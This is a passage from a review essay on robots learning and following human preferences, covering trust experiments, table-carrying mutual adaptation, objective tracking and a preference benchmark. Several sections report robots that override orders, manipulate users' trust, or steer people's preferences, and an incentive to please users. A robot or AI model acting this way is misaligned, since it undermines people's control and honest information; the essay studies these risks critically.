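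Bhat and Shi, however, obtained the good average by running the same inverse reinforcement learning on the choices of earlier participants. Both approaches therefore required inferring objectives from behaviour, and the first experiment calls into question only the need to infer them again for each user during the work.

The second experiment also gave the fixed advisers a particularly bad default. In an earlier study of the same three strategies with 12 people, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, explain that the uniform prior also set the weights of the advisers that didn't adapt. Its average is 0.5, which gives health and time equal weight. This sounds neutral but isn't. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a version of the mission in which an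 injury and a delay each cost 10 points. In that version, sending the armoured robot is worthwhile for the current site only if

w × chance of a gunman > 1 − w

The following thresholds come from this formula:

| Weight on health (w) | Send the armoured robot if the chance of a gunman is above |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100%, so never |
| 0.55 | 82% |
| 0.7 | 43% |
| 0.75 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 25% |
| 0.95 | 5% |

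An adviser with equal weights would never recommend protection, because the delay is certain and injury is only possible. If the costs in the experiment with people were similar, the adaptive adviser was compared with one that kept telling health-conscious students to walk in unprotected. Its better result shows that adapting can make up for a bad default, but almost any sensible default would have been harder to beat.

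The choice of participants also favoured defaults. All 54 were students at the University of Michigan, with an average age in the early twenties, and the informed prior came from the same population. An average represents each member of a group well if they all want similar things. Suppose everyone's weight on health lies between 0.7 and 0.8 and the default is 0.75. Using the default would then lead to wrong advice only at sites where the chance of a gunman is between 25% and 43%. In the simulation, the drone's readings clustered around 10% and 90%, so few sites would fall in that range.

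Now suppose that half the users have a weight of 0.55 and the other half 0.95. The average is still 0.75, but using it would send the armoured robot to many sites where the bold users would rather save time. It would also leave the cautious users without the protection they would want at all the sites with a 10% reading. Bhat and Shi acknowledge that an accurate prior would be harder to get for a more varied population. They add that most people lean towards saving health in this task, and that adapting to the individual might still help where opinion is more evenly divided.

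The University of Michigan's news release about the study, *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* (2024), describes a rehabilitation robot that recommends how hard a patient should exercise. Some patients would accept more pain to recover quickly, while others would prefer a slower recovery with less pain. An exercise programme halfway between the two could easily disappoint both groups.

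Even then, the robot might just ask people for their priorities. Before every mission, Bhat and Shi's participants moved a slider to show how much they valued saving health relative to saving time. The researchers used the setting to score the team's performance but didn't give it to any of the advisers. A fourth adviser that started from the slider setting would have tested whether watching people's choices adds anything to what they can state in a few seconds. It might, because people may set a slider carelessly or act differently once a gunman has shot at them. The answer matters a good deal for the argument that robots should infer objectives from behaviour.

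### More trust, but no better results

Team performance was the average of the percentages of health and time left, weighted by the participant's slider setting. Someone who put 70% on health and finished with 80% of their health and 40% of their time would score 68. This measure favours value alignment because it is based on the participant's own priorities. Yet team performance did not improve significantly in either experiment when the robot adopted those priorities. The University of Michigan release states that team performance improved, but in the second experiment the significant improvement was in how well participants thought they had performed.

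Bhat and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Participants could usually decide without help because they could see the drone's report and the expected search times. They made much the same choices whichever adviser they had, and only the adaptive adviser learned to recommend those choices. On this account, participants trusted its advice because it matched what they were going to do anyway. That agreement is still useful, because disagreeing with an adviser 12 times in 40 is tiring, and reported workload fell from 38 to 31 on a 100-point scale. But advice improves a decision only when it is right and differs from what the person would have done.

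Trust is therefore an awkward measure of success, because it can be too high as well as too low. A person who trusts an adviser that always agrees with them may be less likely to notice a mistake they both make. A better test would include sites where the adviser had important information that the soldier lacked, and would check whether the soldier's trust made them more likely to follow its advice. The adviser did have some extra information about the likely threat at each site, but evidently not enough to affect the results.

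The simulation suggests that the benefit to trust also depends on the level of danger. When gunmen were rare, simulated people trusted even an adviser whose weights were very different from theirs. When gunmen were common, trust collapsed if a cautious person had a bold adviser or a bold person had a cautious one, while an adaptive adviser kept it high. This would fit the scout game, where nothing very bad could happen and trust hardly varied. However, the simulated people trusted advice more whenever it turned out at least as well as the alternative, judged by their own weights, so an adviser with different weights was almost bound to lose their trust. The experiments with real people had gunmen at 23 of the 40 sites, so nobody has yet tested the prediction for safer missions.

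One result of the simulation counts against full alignment. When the person and the adviser were both extremely cautious, trust was generally low even though their weights matched. The adviser recommended protection because it was the better choice on average, but the simulated person judged each recommendation by its outcome, so the advice looked like a waste of time whenever the armoured robot searched an empty building. Bhat and colleagues conclude that fully adopting a very risk-averse person's weights could reduce both performance and trust, and they propose looking for a compromise between the person's weights and the robot's. They also question the assumption, made in most work on value alignment, that a person's priorities are always the best ones for the team.

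An adviser that takes trust into account can also learn to exploit it. The 2023 study mentions an earlier simulation by some of the same researchers, which assumed that people who distrust an adviser do the opposite of what it recommends, so the simulated robot could get its way by manipulating their trust. The later model assumes that these people think for themselves instead, which removes this opportunity only as long as the robot's values match the person's.

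Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, would go further and make the user's satisfaction one of the robot's goals. Their robot would estimate how much its user trusts it and might, for instance, work more slowly for a while to regain lost trust. In a preliminary test, students were told to drive a four-legged robot either competently or incompetently, and observers who didn't know the instruction could largely tell which it was, so a robot's movements do affect what people think of it. Tsoi and colleagues admit that any robot able to influence people for the better could also influence them for the worse by the same means. They argue that robots will influence people in any case, and that designers can build safeguards only if they model the effect openly. This is reasonable, but a robot that earns reward when people are satisfied has an incentive to please them,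 which may conflict with telling a cautious soldier that the building is probably empty.

### Priorities that depend on the situation

Both experiments assumed that the weights stay constant for the whole mission. This was true in the scout game, because the researchers assigned the weights, but it is doubtful for the soldier. Someone with full health and two minutes left will probably take risks they would have refused at the start, and an adviser that averages over the whole mission will be too bold early and too cautious at the end.

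Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Learning State Dependence of Reward Weights on Trust*, let the weights depend on the state of the mission. They used a Mechanical Turk study to learn how people's priorities vary with the situation, then compared an adviser using these state-dependent weights with a constant-weight one in simulation. The state-dependent adviser did better on trust and team performance, especially in missions that passed through a wider range of situations. The researchers had set the risk levels to bring out a difference, so the size of the improvement is a poor guide to ordinary missions. They describe the result as a starting point for an experiment with people.

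## Carrying a table, and objectives that change during work

The robots described so far tried to adapt to what their users wanted. But sometimes a robot has information that its user lacks, and the user is about to do the job in a worse way. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, studied a person and a robot who must turn a table before carrying it out of a room. If the robot faces the door, its forward-facing sensor can detect the exit. If it faces away, the team does worse, but a person who doesn't know about the sensor may prefer that position. The table doesn't move if the partners turn it in opposite directions, so one of them has to change direction.

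### When the robot insists and when it yields

The robot estimates each partner's adaptability, the probability that they will switch to the robot's direction after a disagreement. It considers five values (0, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%) and starts by treating them as equally likely. Each time the person keeps to their own direction, the robot uses Bayes' rule to shift its belief towards the lower values. One refusal lowers its average estimate from 50% to 25%, and a second lowers it to 17%. If the person instead switches at the first opportunity, the average rises to 75%.

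Whether to insist also depends on how much better the robot's way is. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), a follow-up with the same table, scores the better position at 20 and the worse one at 15, and discounts rewards by 10% per step. Consider a simplified robot that can insist for one more step before it gives way. Yielding now is worth 15. If *a* is the person's adaptability, insisting is worth

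0.9 × (20*a* + 15(1 − *a*))

This exceeds 15 when *a* is above one third, so the robot should insist at the start and yield after one refusal. If the worse position scored only 5, the robot should insist as long as the chance of a switch was above 4%. The real planner looks further ahead and also takes into account that by insisting, the robot learns whether the person is adaptable. In simulation, the robot yielded to a completely stubborn partner after two steps.

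### How many people switched

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the method online with 69 people, who clicked buttons to turn the table and watched videos of the result. Participants first chose the position they preferred. To steer them towards the worse position, the researchers told them the table was already turned slightly that way, and excluded anyone who still preferred the robot's choice.

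One group worked with the adaptive robot and another with a fixed robot that never gave way. A third used cross-training, in which the person and the robot swap roles for a round so that the robot can learn the person's preference. Everyone working with the fixed robot switched to the better position, because the table wouldn't move otherwise. With the adaptive robot 57% switched, compared with 26% after cross-training. The adaptive and cross-training groups had 46 members in total, so the difference was about seven people (p = 0.036).

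Participants found the adaptive robot more trustworthy than the fixed one, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048), and no less trustworthy than the cross-trained one. They weren't significantly more satisfied with it than with the fixed robot, perhaps because they had used it only briefly.

In a second experiment, reported in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017), 51 people used a joystick to steer the table-clearing arm towards one of two bottles. Of the 17 people with an obedient robot, 15 went for their original choice in all three trials, while nine of the 16 with an adaptive robot had switched by the last trial. Users of the adaptive robot trusted it more than other participants trusted a robot that ignored the joystick, and not significantly less than users of the obedient robot trusted theirs. However, the researchers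 had warned users of the adaptive and obedient robots that the robot had "a mind of its own", and they don't report giving this warning to the third group, so it may explain some of the difference in trust.

A person carrying a table with a robot can hold the table still, but a user with a joystick has no effect unless the robot responds. A robot that scored only the final result would therefore always ignore a user who chose the worse bottle. To prevent this, Nikolaidis and colleagues subtract a penalty from the score whenever the robot seems to be working against the user. How much the robot respects the user's choice then depends on the size of the penalty, which its designers picked.

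In the follow-up with the table, which had 151 participants, 60% switched direction when the robot only moved. When it could also say "I think I know the best way of doing the task", 79% switched, which wasn't significantly more. When it could instead ask people to turn the table the other way, all of them switched. Trust was as high with the request as without speech, but the researchers could not show the same for the claim to know best. Several people resented that claim, and one said the robot "thinks that he knows better than me". Dropping the words "I think" didn't restore trust.

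### The case for letting people adapt

Most people who carry a table want to get it out quickly and without damage, and which way they turn it is usually just a means to that end. If they choose the worse position, a robot that correctly infers their choice and goes along with it serves their objective badly. More observation wouldn't help, because someone who doesn't know about the sensor will keep choosing that position, and the robot will become ever more certain that they want it.

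On this view, mutual adaptation is a better form of value alignment than obedience. It also requires little of the person, because the robot will soon give way if they refuse to adapt. People adapt to human colleagues all the time, and the trust ratings suggest that they don't much mind adapting to a robot.

The argument depends on the robot being right about which way is better. If the robot faces the door, the person at the other end presumably has to walk out backwards. Someone with a bad back may have had a good reason to choose the other position. For that person, the direction is part of the objective, and the robot's scores of 20 and 15 are wrong. The experiments can't show how often this happens, because the researchers decided in advance which position was better and nobody had to lift anything.

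Yielding also has a drawback later in the work, when people who got their way rarely follow the robot. Nikolaidis and colleagues had expected these people to come to trust the robot and then be more willing to follow it. They had 43 people carry the table four times, and after the second time they reset the robot's estimate of each person's adaptability. People who had insisted trusted the robot more afterwards, but they had also become more confident that they could do the job, and only 13% of them switched to the robot's way in the second half.

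The researchers then had 58 people carry the table and afterwards pass the robot in a corridor. Of those who had insisted on their own way with the table, 79% also insisted in the corridor. Some said they expected the robot to give way because it had done so before. Of those who had adapted to the robot with the table, half insisted in the corridor. A robot that yields may therefore keep people's trust but make them less likely to follow it when its way is better.

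### Tracking an objective that can change

Tracking an objective that can change is a different problem from inferring a fixed one, because old evidence becomes less useful with time. Most of the models described so far assume the objective is fixed. The person in ChefWorld wants the same dish throughout, and the search adviser assumed one set of weights for the whole mission.

Suppose a robot is trying to tell whether its user wants A or B, and each sign it sees is three times as likely under one objective as under the other. It starts from even odds and sees ten signs for A in a row, which raises the odds for A to 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1. If the user then changes to B, each sign for B divides those odds by three, so the robot needs ten of them to return to even odds. When rain sends the mason's crew indoors, such a robot would keep mixing mortar long after the crew had stopped being able to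 use it.

A tracking robot adds one step before each update, to allow for a switch since the last sign. If the chance of a switch is 5%, then

P(A now) = 0.95 × P(A before) + 0.05 × P(B before)

It then applies Bayes' rule. After ten signs for A, this robot gives A a probability of 97.4%, and further signs for A would hardly raise it. Three signs for B lower the probability of A to 81%, 54% and then 28%, so the robot favours B after the third. At that point, the robot that assumes the objective is constant still puts the odds at 2,187 to 1 in favour of A.

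However, the tracking robot also reacts faster to noise. If there are only two kinds of sign, someone who still wants A gives a misleading one a quarter of the time. Eventually they will give three in a row, and the robot will wrongly infer that they have changed their mind. The last column of this table shows how long it takes, on average, for a run of misleading signs to appear when the person wants A throughout.

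| Assumed chance of a switch before each sign | Probability of A after ten signs for A | Signs for B needed to favour B | Average wait for that many misleading signs in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.998% | 11 | 5.6 million signs |
| 1% | 99.5% | 4 | 340 signs |
| 5% | 97.4% | 3 | 84 signs |
| 10% | 94.8% | 2 | 20 signs |
| 20% | 89.3% | 1 | 4 signs |

Assuming even a 1% chance that the user's objective will switch makes the robot far more responsive, and false alarms remain fairly rare. At 20%, a single slip by the user is enough to change the robot's estimate of the objective. The best setting depends on how often people really change what they want and how much harm a wrong guess does.

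Nikolaidis and colleagues ran into a similar problem in a pilot study with 30 people. Their robot looked back only one step to judge whether someone was adapting. Sometimes the person and the robot gave way at the same moment, so they still disagreed. If the person then went back to their original choice, the robot compared this with its own previous move, mistook it for a concession and kept insisting. This happened in 23% of cases, and some participants were very dissatisfied. With a memory of three steps, the robot could recognise that the person was returning to their original choice. The researchers note that a much longer memory would make the robot slow to respond when people actually change.

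A constant chance of switching is only a rough model, because people usually change their minds for a reason. *Becoming Team Members*, a study of how people and robots learn to work together, found that sudden adaptations were the largest group and often followed a discovery, an expectation or a surprise. A robot could therefore assume that a switch is more likely when something happens, such as the start of rain.

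The robot with the bottles does something like this with its own movements. It calculates the chance that the user will switch to the other bottle by multiplying the user's adaptability by the probability the user assigns to the robot heading there. Suppose the user's adaptability is 50%. If the robot moves straight ahead, both bottles look equally likely, so the chance of a switch is 25%. If its movement makes the other bottle look 80% likely, the chance rises to 40%. The model therefore tracks the user's changing goal and treats the robot as one cause of the change.

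A robot can also rely on the user to report a change. *User-Driven Adaptation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats a driver's changing preferences as a source of uncertainty and lets the driver complain when the car's behaviour no longer suits them. In a study with 20 participants, this improved satisfaction. The car avoids reacting to every slip, but the driver has to put up with annoying behaviour before the car adapts.

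### Preferences that take shape during the work

People can also start a job without a settled preference and form one as they work with the robot. Researchers often learn preferences beforehand by showing people several ways of doing a task and asking which they would like. Newman (2024), in *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, objects that these answers may not match what people want once they are doing the task, and that the answers don't capture changes caused by the collaboration itself.

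Newman proposes that the robot learn from ordinary behaviour during the job. In one example, a person hands a robot crockery to put in a cupboard. The robot puts the first piece in the wrong place, the person moves it, and the robot learns that this person likes blue things on the bottom shelf. Newman's method starts from a model trained on many different users and adjusts a small part of it after each correction. In tests, it combined the large model's good start with a simple model's quick adaptation. The simple model alone hadn't caught up after 20 episodes. These results support a good default as much as adaptation, since the method needed both. They also concern how fast a robot can learn a preference, which is easier to test than whether the robot changed the preference.

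Working together is likely to change a person's preference about who should do what. Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2023), in *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, describe a person and a robot unloading a dishwasher. The person doesn't trust the robot with glasses and china but is happy to let it handle the cutlery. The robot can most safely unload plates, because they stand upright. Zhao and colleagues add up three rewards: one for finishing the job, one for what the robot is suited to do and one for what the person would like to do. They give the robot the first two, and it infers the third from what the person picks up. It assumes that the person is noisily rational and that they expect the robot to make the best matching move.

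In one version, the robot also tries to create situations in which the person's next choice will be informative. Zhao and colleagues tested both versions on a simulated tidying task in which some objects took both partners to lift. Each pair repeated the task six times. Seeking information lowered the team's reward in the first round or two, and with error-prone partners it brought at most a marginal gain later. A robot's performance depended heavily on whether its model of people was right. Zhao and colleagues' robots did better with simulated people who behaved as the robots' model predicted, while Fisac and colleagues' pragmatic robot did better with simulated people who taught. A pilot study with real users gave encouraging but preliminary results on how fluent the teamwork felt.

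The model assumes that the person's preference stays the same. But someone who handles the glasses themselves because they don't trust the robot may well let it take over after watching it unload 50 plates without chipping any. The robot would at first treat this change as a mistake, and it would take longer to update the more consistently the person had handled the glasses before.

Research on automated cars, which face a similar problem, offers some evidence that preferences vary with trust. Lee, Dong and colleagues, in *Driving Aggressively or Conservatively?*, found that people who trusted an automated car more preferred it to drive more aggressively and took over from it less often. Sajedinia, Akash and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation*, found that preferences also varied with the traffic situation. These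 are correlations, so preferring aggressive driving may also make people trust the car more.

Adapting to such changes seems to help. In *Toward Adaptive Driving Styles for Automated Driving with Users' Trust and Preferences*, Natarajan, Akash and Misu (2022) studied cars that adjust their driving style to the user. According to Bhat and colleagues' summary, users trusted a car more when it kept adapting to their changing preferences.

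A good default may still suit many users. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), a simulator study of how cars position themselves in their lane, found that only some drivers preferred a style like their own. Most preferred the same passive style, which adjusted to the traffic, and participants had trouble telling the styles apart. A car that adjusts to traffic may therefore need little adaptation to its individual driver.

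### Robots that change what people want

A robot that can change what its user wants can bring their objectives into line by changing the user's instead of its own. The bottle experiment shows that this depends little on whether the robot is right. After each participant had picked a bottle, the researchers declared the other one better, and nine of 16 people switched to it although it had no real advantage. The spoken request raises the same concern, since all the participants who worked with that robot switched, although it never told them why. A robot with a faulty sensor, or one whose maker wanted to save wear on its motors, could have used the same words.

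The experiments don't show whether these people changed their preferences or only their behavior. Everyone who had switched in the first half of the repeated table task followed the robot's way again in the second half, but the robot was again insisting on it, so they may only have been avoiding another disagreement. The preferences were also weak to begin with, because the researchers had prompted them with a remark about the table's starting position. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite research showing that making a choice most often changes people's preferences when those preferences were weak or uncertain. Someone with strong views about how to carry a table would probably be harder to persuade.

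Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems inevitably influence what people want, so designers should govern how a system changes preferences instead of treating them as a fixed target. A robot can influence people even by yielding. The participants who got their way with the table became more confident, although their way was the worse one. In Kanwal and Tran's model, each action affects both the world and the person's preferences, and designers have to control how both change over time. Kanwal and Tran want preferences to develop coherently, in ways that people endorse on reflection and that rest on good information. They would also limit manipulation and leave people more capable when the future is uncertain.

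They distinguish four layers of preference: immediate wants, goals that serve as means to something else, long-term commitments tied to a person's identity, and values. These layers offer a way to limit what a robot should try to persuade people of. If it persuades someone to turn a table the other way, it changes a means, and the person can check whether it worked. Persuading them not to care who leads would come closer to changing their values, which a cobot should generally not do. In practice, it is hard to infer from behaviour which layer a preference belongs to, since the person with a bad back and the person who hasn't noticed the sensor turn the table in the same direction.

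The proposal is a framework that does not specify who decides which changes are good. The same question applies to the other 2026 proposal, Tsoi and colleagues' robot that manages its user's trust.

More modest measures could address part of the problem. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* suggests that the robot could give its actual reason, that its forward camera can't see the door. The person could check this, and might answer that they have a bad back. The paper also suggests that when a job will be repeated, it may be better to let the person watch the robot fail to find the door. The table would be carried badly once, but the person would then change their mind because of what they saw.

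## General-purpose robots told their users' preferences

Someone who wants a mug carried lower can say so instead of pushing the robot's arm. Until recently this helped very little, because robots could act only on commands their programmers had foreseen. A vision-language-action model can attempt almost any instruction, because it has learned to turn camera images and a sentence into action by training on large collections of recorded robot movements. Some robots pair it with a separate planner. According to SiliconANGLE, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 uses one model to draw up a plan and a vision-language-action model to turn that plan into low-level motor commands.

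If these robots reliably did what people told them, there would be much less reason to infer preferences from behaviour. Li and colleagues tested how reliably the robots do this using LIBERO-PeRM, an October 2026 benchmark of 312 simulated tasks. It covers only preferences that the instruction states or implies. The robot has no record of what the user did before, so the scores measure how well it follows a preference, not how well it could infer one from past interaction.

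### Three kinds of preference

Li and colleagues sort preferences by what they constrain. Suppose the task is to put a mug on the table. A motion preference constrains the robot's path or speed, for example by keeping it away from one part of the table. A skill preference changes how the robot performs a single step, such as setting the mug down with the handle facing outward. A user profile describes the person, and the robot must infer from it what to do. If the user likes to protect table surfaces, the robot should put the mug on a coaster.

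The benchmark contains 37 preferences of these kinds. Fifteen people rated how plausible the preferences were in real life, with an average score of 8.35 out of 10.

Each attempt receives two scores. The first records whether the robot finished the task. The second rates how well it respected the user's preference, as 0, ¼, ¾ or 1, and is always 0 if the task failed. Separate scores make it possible to identify robots that finish their tasks but ignore their users' preferences.

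### Before and after training

Six models first tried the tasks without any training on preferences. The best of them, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, finished 97.6% of the tasks that came with no preference. With preferences, it scored as follows before and after Li and colleagues trained it on demonstrations:

| Kind of preference | Finished, before training | Preference score, before | Finished, after training | Preference score, after | Preference score in a new layout, after |
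|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 97.5% | 24.4% | 90.0% | 85.4% | 43.4% |
| Skill | 100% | 25.0% | 78.9% | 76.7% | 26.9% |
| User profile | 19.1% | 19.1% | 86.7% | 85.2% | 20.6% |

The untrained model probably ignored motion and skill preferences almost every time, so a preference score of 25% does not mean that it respected one preference in four. Its score for these preferences is exactly a quarter of its completion rate, which is what it would get if every finished task earned the lowest mark above zero. Ignoring a user profile usually meant failing the task as well, because the profile affects which object or place the robot should choose.

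Training made a large difference, and the trained model usually respected the preference when it finished the task. But the benchmark supplies an average of more than 100 recorded runs per task, which a manufacturer could provide for common preferences but a household could hardly provide for its own.

A model trained first on ordinary tasks and then on preferences finished only 52% of the ordinary tasks. A model trained on a mix of the two finished 91% of them, but it finished only 67% of tasks with motion preferences, compared with 90% after training on preferences alone.

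Mixed training helped most when the instruction only hinted at the preference. For example, the user might say that a mug has just come out of the microwave and is too hot to touch, without telling the robot to pick it up by the handle. The preference score on such instructions was 70% after mixed training and 43% after training on preferences alone. Even a robot that works entirely from instructions must therefore infer some preferences, because people often give the reason for a preference without stating the preference.

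### New layouts, combinations and conflicts

The last column of the table shows how badly the trained model did on familiar tasks with familiar preferences in a new layout. Demonstrations from a wider range of layouts helped more than extra demonstrations from the same ones. Adding examples of the same tasks without any preference also helped. Both results suggest that the model had partly tied each preference to the scenes where it was demonstrated. The model also did poorly when both the task and the layout changed.

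People often want two things at once, such as speed and a particular grip. After learning two preferences separately, the model satisfied both in 25% of attempts. It could not separate preferences it had learned as a pair. Li and colleagues trained it on a pair and on one of the two preferences alone, then asked for the other alone. The model finished 37.5% of the tasks but never respected the requested preference.

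The model did even worse when instructions conflicted. When two preferences were incompatible, its preference score dropped from 63% to 48%, even though it got credit for respecting either one. When a preference was incompatible with the task, the model completed the task in 33% of attempts, followed the preference in 29% and did neither in 38%. A human helper would probably ask which mattered more, but the benchmark doesn't test whether a robot notices a conflict or asks about it.

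### The case for instruction

Most of these failures come from a lack of skill, and better training will probably reduce them. Instruction also has advantages that don't depend on the robot's skill. It works on the first day, before the robot has seen its user do anything. It can cover situations that have never come up, such as a guest with a nut allergy, and a user can override a habit of many years with one sentence. Users also know what they have told the robot and can take it back, whereas the commanders in the scout game had to guess what their robots had learned.

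In both search experiments, people could have stated the priorities in a few seconds, but the researchers withheld them from the machines. A designer would simply give the machines those priorities.

Those who favour telling robots what users want can also point out that inferring preferences from behaviour requires a model of how people make mistakes, and that this model is often wrong. A person who says "by the handle, please" is unlikely to mean the opposite, although what people say is far from perfect evidence of what they want.

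### What people leave out

A robot can follow an instruction perfectly and still disappoint the person who gave it. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, give the example of someone who asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The robot uses the nearest tea leaves, which are poor ones from the bottom of the cupboard. The user wanted good tea but forgot to say so, or never considered that the robot might use anything else. Asking the user "is that all?" would not help much, because people leave out whatever they can't imagine being otherwise, such as the need for water in tea.

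People also misjudge what the robot will do. Suppose the user explains how to make the tea: fetch the ladder, climb it, and take down the good leaves. This robot can't climb ladders, so it can't carry out the plan. But the plan still reveals something about what the user wants, and Mechergui and Sreedharan propose a way to use it:

1. The robot simulates the plan as the user imagines it and notes everything that would be true at the end. The tea would contain good leaves, the ladder would stand by the cupboard, and the robot would have used it.
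2. The user's real goal must be some part of this list. If the robot can achieve the whole list by its own means, it does so without asking anything.
3. Otherwise, it asks about one item at a time, starting with the questions most likely to settle whether it can satisfy the user. Here it might ask whether the ladder matters.
4. It stops asking once it has a plan that covers everything the user might still want, or once it knows that it can't do the job.

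The tea problem took 4.2 questions on average. The robot needed no questions on 13 of 25 standard planning problems, but on one of the others it asked about 29 of 55 possible items, more than most people would answer about a chore. The tests had no human participants, and the method assumes that the robot already knows exactly what its user believes about it, which a real robot would have to infer.

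### Objects and amounts that are hard to describe

Some preferences are clear to the user but hard to put into words. In *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*, Lee, Mo and Han (2026) asked a real robot arm to select the user's object from three of the same type. Given an instruction such as "select my slipper", it succeeded 30% of the time, about as often as guessing would. When a language model added a detailed description of the object, success rose only to 40–45%. With a few reference photographs, success reached 80%. The software finds the object that best matches the photographs, tints it red in the robot's camera images and changes the instruction to ask for the red one.

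This is a problem for verbal instruction, but a much smaller one for the broader approach of telling the robot what the user prefers. The user still communicates the preference directly, using a camera instead of words, and the robot doesn't have to infer it by watching someone drink from the cup.

Robots can also have difficulty with how much to change a movement. In *TacStyle*, Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues (2026) consider a user who wants a robot to wipe a table "a bit more firmly". A model that has learned only the words "firm" and "gentle" may jump straight to its firmest wipe. TacStyle instead arranges recorded movements along a single scale, so that equal steps change the movement by similar amounts. A language model uses the meanings of the two ends to pick a number between them.

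Robledo and colleagues tested this on simulated wiping and on a real arm that folded a T-shirt with a human operator. On average, TacStyle came closer to the intended style than models that responded to the words directly. Those models did about as well only when someone had labelled every style in their training data, while TacStyle needed labels for only the two extremes. The difference was clearest when the operator repeated a request. When asked several times in a row to fold "a bit more loosely than before", TacStyle loosened the fold step by step, but the other models soon settled on one tightness, which was similar whether the request was for a looser or a tighter fold.

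No users took part. A language model wrote all the requests, and each task had only one scale. The system's instructions also define "slightly more" in advance as a step of about 10% to 20% of the range, so someone who says "a bit" and means a lot would have to repeat the request every time. To avoid that, the robot would have to learn how the person uses the word from their reactions, so even this system, which supports the case for instruction, would need some inference.

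### When to disobey an order

A robot's estimate of what its user wants can conflict with the user's orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what the user wants. The second robot estimates the user's feature weights from all the orders so far, then takes the best action by those weights, even if the user has just ordered a different one.

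They prove that if the robot's model of the person is correct, the ideal inferring robot never does worse on average than the obedient one, and does better unless the person always gives the best possible order. This is because an obedient robot copies each mistake, while an inferring robot can average over many orders. As an invented example, if a person picks the better of two grips 75% of the time, a robot that obeys will do the same, but a robot that follows the majority of nine such orders will use the better grip 95% of the time. People who make more mistakes have more to gain in the long run, although the robot takes longer to learn what they want.

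Any robot that gains in this way must sometimes disobey, and as it learns, it eventually follows an order only when it would have chosen the same action anyway. This is acceptable only while its model of the person's preferences is right. If the model lacks a feature that the person cares about, the robot will be less obedient than it should be, and it may do worse than if it had followed every order. Suppose someone tells a robot to take the long route to the kitchen because a baby is asleep near the short route. A robot whose model has no feature for noise can only interpret the instruction as a preference for long routes or as a mistake.

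Extra features that don't matter to the person are less harmful. They make the robot more obedient, but it still does better than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few. With the hand-corrected arm, however, a long list of features made a missing one harder to detect.

They also suggest a way for the robot to check its own model. A robot that starts with no assumptions about its user and picks the weights that best explain the orders so far should follow nearly every first order, because some set of weights almost always makes that order the best choice. If the robot is about to refuse a first order, its model is probably missing something, and it should obey. This check doesn't work for a robot with strong prior beliefs, because it may refuse a first order just for being unusual.

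The proof assumes that the person's preferences stay the same. In practice, people often give an order because they have changed their minds, and then eight earlier orders would give the robot a reason to ignore the only one that still applies. Disobeying some orders could also do more harm than disobeying others. Milli and colleagues think a self-driving car should give way to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident. For now, they would have robots err on the side of obedience, which seems sensible for a robot that has only recently started working with its user.

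### Watching, listening and asking

Several recent systems use both instructions and behaviour. For example, BALI, a cooking assistant that Ghose and colleagues presented in December 2025, uses what a person does next to interpret an opening request such as "a quick Italian dinner". They tested it on 967 simulated meals averaging 23 steps, without giving it the list of possible recipes.

| System | Unnecessary steps per meal | How often its best guess at the dish was right |
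|---|---|---|
| Uses only the person's actions | 11.8 | 50% |
| Uses only conversation (Ma and colleagues' method) | 13.4 | 57% |
| BALI without questions | 4.9 | 58% |
| BALI with questions | 3.1 to 4.1, depending on the language model | 75% to 79% |

When it asked no questions, BALI was hardly better than the conversational method at naming the dish, but it took far fewer unnecessary steps. One likely reason is that the right dish was nearly always among its top three guesses, and similar dishes share many steps. The robot with the shared task list benefited in the same way when it confused two tasks but could usefully do a third. Unlike the conversational method, BALI also plans several steps ahead, so some of the improvement may not come from combining words and actions.

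Asking questions helped BALI most in identifying the dish. It asks the question it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. For example, if it can't tell whether someone is making oatmeal or a parfait, it asks whether they want something warm or chilled. It needed only about two questions per meal.

The simulated cooks never made a mistake or changed their minds. Ghose and colleagues also tried BALI with a real robot arm, but only in three trials with members of their research group, who announced each action aloud. The robot took 12 to 14 seconds to decide on each step. One participant complained that it had started blending before all the ingredients were there. The system can run on a robot, but three trials are too few to show that it helps people.

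*Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang et al., 2026) tested a method called PIE with more people and got weaker results. In the test, a robot passes ingredients to a person who assembles a pizza. The person may want the cheese on before the sauce, or no more than two ingredients on the table at a time. They can press a button to approve or reject what the robot does, and PIE learns from both this feedback and how they make the pizza. It assumes that the same preferences apply to both partners, so a person who keeps clearing the table probably doesn't want the robot to fill it.

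In simulation, combining both sources reduced the error in the estimated preferences to 0.15, compared with 0.24 for actions alone and 0.25 for buttons alone. With 21 people making three pizzas each, the errors were 0.85, 0.91 and 1.01 respectively, and the overall effect of the source was not significant (p = 0.07). The researchers also calculated that the robot would have acted against the person's preferences 33% of the time with actions alone, 36% with both sources and 47% with buttons alone.

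The robot didn't adapt to people while working with them, so these figures come from recordings. The participants had also chosen their preferences from a list the experimenter explained beforehand. They could have read their choice out to the robot, which would have given it more information than PIE had learned after three pizzas.

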